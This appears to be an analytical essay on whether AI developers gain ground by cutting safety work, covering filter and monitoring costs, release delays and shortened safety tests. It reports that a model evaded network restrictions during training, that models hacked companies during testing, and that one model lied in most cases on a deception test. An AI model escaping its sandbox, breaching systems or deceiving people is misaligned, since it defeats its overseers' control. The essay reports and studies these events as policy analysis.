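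A small loss of general ability could matter more than all the diverted compute. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, losing one point equals about 26 days of progress, compared with 10 to 16 days for the whole safety share of compute. But this applies only if the lab's own researchers use the weaker model. A lab can keep a version without some of the restrictions for its own work, as Moonshot's unfiltered version shows, and release the safer one. This requires some extra training, and the lab takes on the risk of using the less restricted model internally.

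### Running costs

The overhead of filtering requests and answers has fallen quickly. Anthropic built a filter to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded in tests 86% of the time against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% with the filter. That first version, from 2025, added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

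Its successor adds only about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, because it checks conversations in two stages. A probe that uses very little compute monitors Claude's internal activity in every conversation, and a stronger classifier checks only the conversations that the probe flags. The probe flags about 5.5% of conversations, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*.

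The new filter also performs better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. The paper also reports a 40-fold reduction in compute, but that is relative to another classifier built for the same study. Compared with the first version's 23% compute overhead, the reduction is about 23-fold.

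Suppose a lab filters all its customer traffic, keeps its service unchanged and takes the extra compute from capability research. Under Gan's allocation, a filter that adds 23% would delay arrival by about 40 days over the 18-month period, and one that adds 1% would delay it by a day and a half. If the lab instead covered the extra compute by raising prices or slowing its answers, the filter would cause no delay.

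Monitoring AI agents inside the company is different, because their work is part of the research and no customer pays for it. Suppose a monitor uses a tenth as much compute as the agents it watches (an invented figure). If agents used all the compute for capability research, monitoring them would set the lab back 16 days in Gan's model. But EconoTimes reports that AI-driven work made up only about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in July. Monitoring that part alone would set the lab back about two days, and the delay would grow as AI took over more of the research. Larsen and Dean's proposed records of compute use list monitoring separately, so they would show how much compute it actually uses.

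### What a careless lab would drop

A careless lab would still train its models on human preferences, because its product would be worse without that training, and it would try to reduce mistakes because customers want reliable models. It might also keep a misuse filter with a 1% overhead, if only to avoid scandals. A rival that does the same work out of caution therefore doesn't fall behind the careless lab by doing it.

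The careless lab would be more likely to drop research into dangers that don't yet affect its products, careful monitoring of its own agents, and safety training that makes its best internal model worse at research. The freed compute would probably save it days or a few weeks. Avoiding the loss in model performance could be worth more, but nobody has measured how much safety training weakens the models that frontier labs use for their own research.

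Better techniques may narrow this gap, as they did for misuse filters, but they can't for precautions that work by making a model less capable. If Moonshot removed hacking material and the model's score on the hacking test didn't fall, the removal would have failed.

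## First to train and first to deploy

When Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi's training, it made the model less capable. Many other precautions don't change a model's abilities and only control who can use it and when. Whether a developer gains by skipping them depends on which event ends the race: a developer first having a dangerous capability in a trained model, its staff first using that model, or its first release of the model to others.

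| Finishing line | Harm that becomes possible | Precautions that come before it |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model has the capability | Thieves copy the weights, or the model breaks out of its training or test environment | Securing the weights and computing clusters, filtering data, monitoring training |
| The developer's own staff use the model | The model damages internal systems, sabotages research or passes its flaws on to its successor | Testing before internal use, waiting periods, monitoring, limits on access |
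| Outsiders use the model | Customers misuse it for cyberattacks or weapons | Misuse filters, release tests, outside evaluation, staged access |

Skipping release tests speeds up only a model's release. To develop the capability sooner, a developer has to skip something that delays training, such as a security upgrade. It can also give its researchers the model sooner by dropping checks on internal use, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

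Whether training first or deploying first matters more depends on the danger. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon needs access to the model, through a release or a theft. But a model that automates AI research speeds up that research as soon as the developer's own staff can use it, so a company could make very fast progress for a period with a model that the public never sees.

Some of the danger starts during training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, reports that in about 0.01% of training episodes the model got past network restrictions and downloaded data from the internet as a shortcut to completing its task. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used this access only for the task. The company has since cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). Starting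 in April, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, which presumably slowed its products more than its research.

### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Around 2018, Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started a side project to build a chatbot that talked like a person. Noam Shazeer, another Google engineer, later joined him. Their bot, first called Meena and then LaMDA, could argue about philosophy and make puns. Business Insider, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that executives resisted launching it because it didn't meet Google's safety and fairness standards. Google had a working chatbot at least a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

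Google still held back its bot after ChatGPT appeared. That December, The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that the company was worried its bot would give convincing but wrong answers. According to Gizmodo, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean told staff that such mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products, a risk that start-ups didn't face.

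Google had commercial as well as safety reasons to keep LaMDA private. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, the software executive Aaron Levie points out that a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click around the web. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* reports that executives feared for a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion. Google might therefore have withheld LaMDA even if it had been sure the bot was harmless.

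The delay gave OpenAI the first mass audience. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days. By February 2023 Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritise a response, according to an internal memo described by Fortune (2023). Google then rushed out a chatbot called Bard, and the debut hurt the company's reputation, much as its executives had feared.

Releasing first would not necessarily have won Google those users. Meta released its BlenderBot chatbot three months before ChatGPT, and few people cared. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, found BlenderBot boring and blamed Meta for being too careful about what it could say. Meta's caution lost it users by making the chatbot dull.

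Google's research may also have been slower than it could have been, but it is hard to separate the cause from the slow release. In December 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company had underinvested in AI and failed to scale up fast enough after publishing the research behind modern language models. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people". A company that doesn't plan to release a chatbot has less reason to spend heavily on training a better one, though Google could have trained larger models and kept them private.

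Google had caught up in capability by the spring of 2025 at the latest. Epoch AI's list of leading models shows Gemini 2.5 Pro taking the top score on Epoch's capabilities index on 31 March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later.

### The first Claude

Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was. Claude came out in March 2023, according to NDTV, which implies that Anthropic could have released it around September 2022. OpenAI's chatbot would then have come out only two or three months later.

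During the delay, Anthropic let selected outsiders use the model in a closed beta around the end of 2022, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*. So Anthropic had some feedback from users, though much less than OpenAI was getting from ChatGPT.

Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei called the decision to delay Claude's release "very commercially expensive", but he gave no figure. Anthropic's loss is also hard to estimate because nobody knows whether an unfamiliar company's chatbot would have become as popular as ChatGPT did. Anthropic could keep training better models during the delay, and no public evidence shows that the delay slowed its research.

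The race Anthropic had hoped to avoid began anyway a few months later, so the delay probably gave the industry little extra time for safety work.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced the model but gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the partners. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced them twice in several hundred attempts.

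According to the system card, Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily as a precaution against misuse by outsiders, and its own researchers could still use the model.

Other customers waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, on 9 June. By then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos-class models for 15 weeks. Later in June the company withdrew these models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Anthropic didn't choose that interruption, so it shouldn't be attributed to the company's caution.

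Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost by restricting its best model. It held the model back from general sale for nine weeks and offered partners $100 million in usage credits, but it kept selling its older models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially to go public just over a week before releasing Fable 5, so the restriction did little to stop it from seeking investment.

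Anthropic also lost feedback that could have made the model safer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers don't really know what a model can do until a million people use it. Testing with a few partners is safer, but it reveals fewer of the unexpected uses that might become dangerous with a later model.

Little evidence suggests that the restriction slowed research. In March, while Mythos was available internally, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, according to Quartz (2026). People often misjudge their own productivity, and the survey doesn't show how much of the gain came from Mythos. But any benefit Mythos brought to their research came without a public release.

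OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Mythos Preview. How close it came depends on the test:

| Test of hacking ability | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's combined cybersecurity index | About 7 months ahead of the trend | 2–3 months ahead |
| CyberGym benchmark | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Simulated attack on a company network | 6 of 10 attempts succeeded | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded |

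Epoch AI's index suggests that Mythos had a lead of four to five months, but the CyberGym scores reported in *How good is Mythos?* suggest almost none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, ran the network test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos also became the first model to complete a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI got these results with a newer version of Mythos than the one it first tested. A rival therefore came fairly close to Mythos within weeks of the announcement, but probably didn't match it.

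Anthropic has since found a way to restrict a model that should cost it much less revenue than withholding the whole model did, because customers who don't work on hacking or biology give up very little. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the public Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. In November only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2, but other customers could use Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards.

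### Whether a lost first release lasts

Almost four years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI still has the largest consumer audience. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reports October figures from the web analytics company Similarweb. The table shows them alongside late-October scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

| Company | Share of visits to generative AI websites | Best score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
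| OpenAI | 55.7% | 169 |
| Google | 24.2% | 166 |
| Anthropic | 11.5% | 169 |

Google's share was up from 13.6% a year earlier but down from a peak of about 27.8% in May. Anthropic's rose from 2.3% to 11.5% over the same year. These figures exclude mobile apps, so they don't count many people who use Gemini on Android phones.

Google is closer by other measures. ChatGPT's share among AI assistant apps had fallen below half by the end of May. Google's Gemini app reached a billion monthly users on 11 August, about ten weeks after ChatGPT, according to *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026). But OpenAI said that ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in July, which is harder to reach than a billion monthly users.

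Google therefore seems to have lost a lead among consumers by releasing late, and it hasn't recovered that lead even though it can put Gemini in front of people through Search and Android. Its position at the frontier has suffered much less. Anthropic, which also let OpenAI go first, had a fifth of ChatGPT's web traffic in October and an equally good model by Epoch's measure. Three companies are too few to establish how much releasing later matters in general, but they do show that a developer can lose the consumer market and still compete to train the best model.

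### Models that only their developers use

Before Mythos, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as the tests it ran during training looked good enough. For Mythos, it added a 24-hour review before widespread internal use. Several teams ran about a dozen checks at once, including replaying a week of real internal coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The teams found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

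A rival that skipped such a review would gain a day at most. But according to the system card, the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which staff discovered only during monitored internal use. The behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long tasks, which are hard to simulate in a day. A review thorough enough to find it would probably take much longer, so a careless rival would save more time by skipping it. Adequate checks may therefore delay developers for longer than the checks they do today.

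Developers also run internal models with fewer safeguards than public ones. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher, who told journalists in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into another company's systems. Anthropic has acknowledged that it was running Claude without the monitoring it uses on public versions when the model hacked three companies during testing.

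Running a model without safeguards isn't always cutting corners. Testers sometimes remove them to see what a model can do at its most dangerous, as Anthropic does in some tests for its scaling policy. Weak monitoring of a model that could reach real systems is harder to defend. Chan said missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some incidents, but didn't link them to a particular one.

These admissions weaken the assumption that developers differ much in caution before release. If OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the same internal safeguards, neither gains time on the other. They may still differ a lot in caution, but Chan suspects that published safety tests don't reflect how the companies have used their models, so outsiders can't easily tell which is more careful.

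The gap between public and internal models also seems to be growing. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

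Most of these sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the companies' replies partly support the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

This makes the order of public releases a worse guide to who is ahead. If companies hold models back for different lengths of time, the order partly reflects how cautious each is about releasing to the public. The more cautious company could appear to be behind while it has a secret lead like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

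Research results partly reveal what the companies are hiding. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. These results show that a company has a strong model, but not when the model finished training or whether a quieter rival has a better one.

### Whether slow releases eventually slow training

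A developer that releases a model late may also train its later models late, because it waits longer for revenue to buy chips, for users to show it what to improve, and for the investment a popular product attracts. If so, skipping release tests still helps a developer reach a dangerous capability first, though indirectly.

The size of the effect depends on who pays for research. Suppose a lab releases every model three months late and its revenue would otherwise grow fourfold a year. Its revenue at any date is then 29% lower, because it equals what the lab would have earned three months earlier. The table shows illustrative results from Gan's formula for an 18-month race, given the resulting loss of compute. It assumes the lab's compute falls in proportion to its budget and research keeps the same share.

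| Share of the compute budget that comes from customers | Loss of research compute | Delay in reaching the capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Half | 15% | 27 days |
| All | 29% | 2 months |

With five otherwise equal labs and a spread of two months, a 27-day delay would reduce the careful lab's chance of coming first from 20% to about 11%, and a two-month delay would reduce it to about 5%. So holding back every model could badly hurt a lab that depends on its customers, even if it never postpones a training run.

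The real effect is probably smaller for a single delay like the nine weeks for Mythos, because revenue can recover once the model is out. Companies also commit to chips and data centres well in advance, so lost revenue may not reduce compute until much later, and a race that ends within a year or so could be over by then. But the effect could come sooner for a lab that needs to raise money, if investors treat a slow release as a sign that it has fallen behind.

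Google had the money to train large models without selling a chatbot, but it apparently lacked the urgency until ChatGPT succeeded, which also made Meta hurry. Releasing first therefore has a disadvantage that the argument about revenue leaves out. It shows rivals what is possible and encourages them to spend more on catching up.

Anthropic had no advertising business to support it, but it could sell older models while it held Mythos back. With Fable, it can now sell the new model too and restrict only the most dangerous uses. Both approaches weaken the link between a careful release and slower training. They would work less well if, as some of Mills's sources fear, the best models became too dangerous to release even with safeguards. Careful labs would then have to rely on revenue from older models and narrower products, while a competitor willing to sell its best model could take their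 customers and use the revenue to buy more chips.

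## What developers gained by shortening safety tests

If developers lose customers and money by releasing models carefully, they should gain something by hurrying. Several have reportedly shortened or skipped safety work before a launch. For the five cases below, no published figure shows how much earlier the model came out as a result.

### Two hurried launches at OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Three people later said that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new test procedure for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. The tests took one week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, described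 the timing as "squeezed".

OpenAI denied cutting corners, but its spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, according to Windows Central. The announcement came a day before Google's annual developer conference, and a later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI brought the date forward to beat Google. The reports don't give the length of the original test plan, so the time saved could be anything from a few days to several weeks.

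In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but some testers of o3 had less than a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

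The shorter testing period doesn't show that OpenAI gained nearly six months, because during GPT-4's six months the company was also improving the model in response to what testers found. If OpenAI had held o3 back that long, it would have come out in October 2025, two months after its successor, GPT-5.

A better comparison is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. A developer that allows only one week saves about three weeks. If both rivals waited the full four weeks, that would raise its chance of releasing first from 33% to about 44% in the earlier calculation for three equal labs with a two-month spread.

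But giving outside evaluators only a week doesn't put a developer ahead if its rivals do the same. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had only one week.

o3 came out 22 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro and took over the top score on Epoch AI's index. Three more weeks of testing would have extended the gap between the releases to 43 days, delaying o3's rise in the public rankings but not its training.

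### Faster testing or less testing

OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The claim about efficiency is easy to believe, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and another model can grade the answers. Automating tests isn't cutting corners if they remain just as thorough.

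The length of a test period is therefore a poor measure of care. An outsider would also need to know which tests the developer ran, which version of the model it tested, how hard testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how long staff had to act on the results.

The reports on OpenAI suggest that it dropped some tests altogether, which automation wouldn't explain. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models, or training them further on specialised material, to test how dangerous they could become if misused, for example to help with biological weapons. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models.

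OpenAI also tested checkpoints instead of the finished model. A former member of its technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, said it was bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released versions. If so, this is a sensible way to let testing overlap with training, and it should count as a shortcut only if later training adds abilities that nobody tests.

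It's harder to save time on bringing out a model's abilities. METR said it tested o3 for "a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it expected higher scores with more effort. METR said o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, had not performed better than the best public model already tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities.

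A short test can show that a model is dangerous but is much worse at showing that a model is safe. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or repeat tests that failed. One tester of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

People also need time to interpret results and decide what to do about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how much time their safety teams had for this before deployment. It describes a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management. Automation saves little time at this stage unless the developer also automates the decision.

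A developer could check whether its new testing procedure is more efficient by applying it to an old model with known problems. If a one-week procedure found the problems that GPT-4's testers took two months to find, the developer would have good evidence that it was testing faster, but if the procedure missed them, it was testing less. On the available evidence, OpenAI probably did some of both, and outsiders can't tell how much of the time saved came from faster testing and how much from less testing.

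### Safety reports that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without the usual safety report, according to Promptfoo (2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed 22 days later, on 16 April. Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the six-page card "meager", according to Fortune. Google published a longer report in late June, but British lawmakers still accused the company of a breach of trust in August. Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, as Fortune (2025) reports.

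If Google's account is right, it tested the model on time and delayed only the report. Outsiders could not examine the results before people started using the model, but the delay would not have made the model itself more dangerous.

Publishing the card late may still have helped Google. The card came out on the same day as o3, so if Google had waited until then to release the model, it would never have been alone at the top of Epoch's index. But Google could have saved at most 22 days, because it might have written the six-page card much sooner if the launch had depended on it.

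In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Researchers at rival companies objected. One, quoted by Futurism, said that Google and OpenAI at least did some testing before release and documented it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities.

About six weeks after the launch, xAI published its first model card and a risk framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises the framework for using MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, as its main safeguard against loss of control. The framework allowed xAI to deploy a model only if it lied in less than half of the cases. A later addition to the article reports that xAI's next model, Grok Code Fast 1, lied in 71.9% of them. xAI released it anyway, arguing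 that it was less capable than Grok 4 and meant for programming. A developer that waives its own limit when a model fails saves the time it would have taken to fix the model, which could be much longer than the time needed to write a report.

Late reports are fairly common. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers had reported 191 of 1,493 evaluations (13%) of matters such as fairness and environmental costs only after release. But since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A late report therefore offers less of an advantage than it did in 2025.

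### A safeguard that OpenAI says it didn't need

The clearest case from 2026 is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. It was the first model OpenAI classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's safety framework calls for extra protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

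The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without this protection. OpenAI answered that its framework requires the protection only when a model can also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for whether a model can work this way. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

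OpenAI skipped nothing that its rules required, if its reading of them is right. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI left out a safeguard, but nobody has published an estimate of how long adding it would have taken. The dispute shows that a developer can reduce its safety work by reading its rules narrowly, without rushing any tests. A developer can also change the rules, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its framework, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

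### Where the developers stood later

| Model | What the developer reportedly cut | Possible time saved | Rival it hoped to beat | Six months later | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests squeezed into a week | Days or weeks | Google, according to a lawsuit | Ahead in reasoning with o1-preview | Ahead on Epoch's index with o3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Prompt safety report | Up to 22 days | None named | Behind OpenAI's GPT-5 | Among the three leaders |
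| o3, April 2025 | Length and probably depth of tests | About 3 weeks, measured against the EU code | Google, Meta and xAI | Ahead with GPT-5 | Behind Anthropic on hacking tests with GPT-5.5 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Safety report, perhaps some tests | Up to 6 weeks for the report | None named | Behind the three leaders | Still behind with Grok 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Protection against misbehaviour (disputed) | Unknown | Anthropic, in coding | Still behind in software engineering by the autumn | Not yet known |

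The immediate gains were small and short-lived. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet about five weeks after GPT-4o, and it beat GPT-4o on most of the benchmarks Anthropic published. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after xAI released Grok 4.

OpenAI did well over the longer periods, but it was already a leader with a lot of compute and many of the best researchers, and it would probably have stayed near the front with more careful tests. Its advantage in late 2024 came mainly from training models to reason, a discovery that a hurried GPT-4o launch doesn't explain. Coding results support the selection claim less, since GPT-6 Astra was still three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index in the autumn of 2026.

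xAI had published the least about its safety work, and it did not take the lead. In June 2026, Musk said that early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Claude Opus or perhaps ahead of it, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). But earlier that month Anthropic had released the more powerful Claude Fable 5. This is evidence against the idea that carelessness is enough to win, but the selection claim needs only that it helps. xAI might have been even further behind if it had tested more, and differences in staff or engineering could explain the gap.

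To find a lasting effect, researchers would need to know when each model finished training and when the developer's own staff began using it, not just when it was released. They could then check whether a shortened test also made the next model arrive sooner.

A developer's caution also changes over time, which makes a simple ranking unreliable. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of Astra while it strengthened its security, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. By early October, it had cancelled another model over safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A halt in training could easily delay OpenAI by more time than it had saved by hurrying o3's tests.

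### Whose shortcuts become public

Three of the five cases involve OpenAI, partly because its staff speak publicly more often. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes an open letter about AI risks signed by 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of 12 of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little time for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI says it continues to improve its safety measures.

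Insiders also reported cuts unrelated to a launch. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI. The New Yorker found that the team received only about 1–2%, according to Tech Brew. Similar cuts at a company with more discreet employees might never become public.

Companies that publish more give critics more evidence, so a count of known shortcuts could make a fairly open developer look less cautious than a more secretive rival that tested less. The one-week limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluators is public because Anthropic reported it. When xAI released Grok 4, outsiders had no document they could use to check Hendrycks's statement that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities.

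## Whether careless organisations are also less competent

xAI published less about its safety work in 2025 than its main rivals did, and it didn't pull ahead of them. Perhaps a company that neglects safety also tends to neglect the rest of its engineering. If so, the least cautious developer may save weeks on safety and lose them to bad code, failed training runs or the departure of good staff. The selection claim assumes that this doesn't happen, or at least that the losses are smaller than the savings.

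### Good management or a trade-off

According to the good-management hypothesis, the same habits make an organisation safe and fast. Managers who notice problems early, keep equipment in order and listen to staff will have fewer accidents and fewer delays, so careless labs should be slower. Under the trade-off hypothesis, careless labs should be faster, because safety and output compete for the same hours and money, and a firm that spends less on safety can spend more on its product.

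Comparing careful and careless organisations can show whether careless ones tend to be slower, but it can't fully separate the effect of safety work from the effect of management. If bad managers cause both accidents and delays, careless labs will tend to be slow, even though adding three weeks of tests would make a badly run lab slower still. To learn whether safety work itself slows an organisation down, researchers also need cases where something outside the organisation changes how much of that work it does.

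Both hypotheses can hold at different levels of carelessness. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for a project that needs 40 weeks of work apart from checks and repairs:

| Weeks spent on checks | Weeks spent redoing faulty work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 46 |
| 6 | 2 | 48 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 53.5 |

A lab that cuts its checks from twelve weeks to two finishes seven and a half weeks sooner, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts. If it then drops the last two weeks of checks, it finishes six weeks later than it would have with them. The fastest lab is fairly careless but not the most careless, because it keeps only the checks that save more time than they take.

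### Injuries at work

The best-known evidence for the trade-off is Pagell and colleagues' *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), which followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon and found that those with safe workplaces were less likely to survive and survived for less time. The data run from 1989 to 2014, and an organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under new owners, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*.

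Rosbach (2020), in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, reports on a study in which organisations with disabling injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The researchers judged safety by these claims, which covered injuries that forced a worker to take at least three days off or were likely to disable them permanently. The survival advantage was greatest for large, old companies. Those with more than 100 employees did better with claims than without until the claims reached about $9 million a quarter, which almost never happens. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing, and expensive claims were more likely to hurt companies that were small, young or growing fast.

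This large study doesn't establish that neglecting safety helped these companies, because its data can't show why companies with claims lasted longer. A factory with many orders has more people working longer hours, which may lead to more injuries, and the same orders may lower its risk of bankruptcy. The study also measured survival rather than speed, and a company can last for decades without being first to do anything.

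Other research suggests a mechanism. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* describes work by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, who found more injuries at US companies under pressure to meet investors' earnings expectations. They attribute the additional injuries to managers raising workloads and spending less on safety. An AI lab hurrying to release a model before a rival is under similar pressure.

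Random safety inspections come closer to an experiment because they don't depend on how well a company is run. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson published a study comparing 409 firms in dangerous industries that were randomly inspected in California between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that weren't inspected. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings and survival didn't change. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

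The department rates the evidence as only moderate. Inspectors chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which list the inspectors chose from, so they had to find comparison firms themselves.

The same researchers later avoided this problem by studying a federal programme that used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that the study covered 13,251 workplaces, most of them with two to four times the average injury rate. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, but this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers again found no significant effect on business.

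The results of the inspection studies are compatible with those from Oregon. An inspector who makes a dangerous factory fix its worst hazards is probably asking for fairly cheap improvements, which are unlikely to put it out of business. The Oregon comparison includes companies that try to prevent nearly all injuries, which can cost far more. If AI labs are similar, a very careless lab could adopt a few basic precautions with almost no delay, but a lab that tried to match the most careful one would lose time.

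### Software teams

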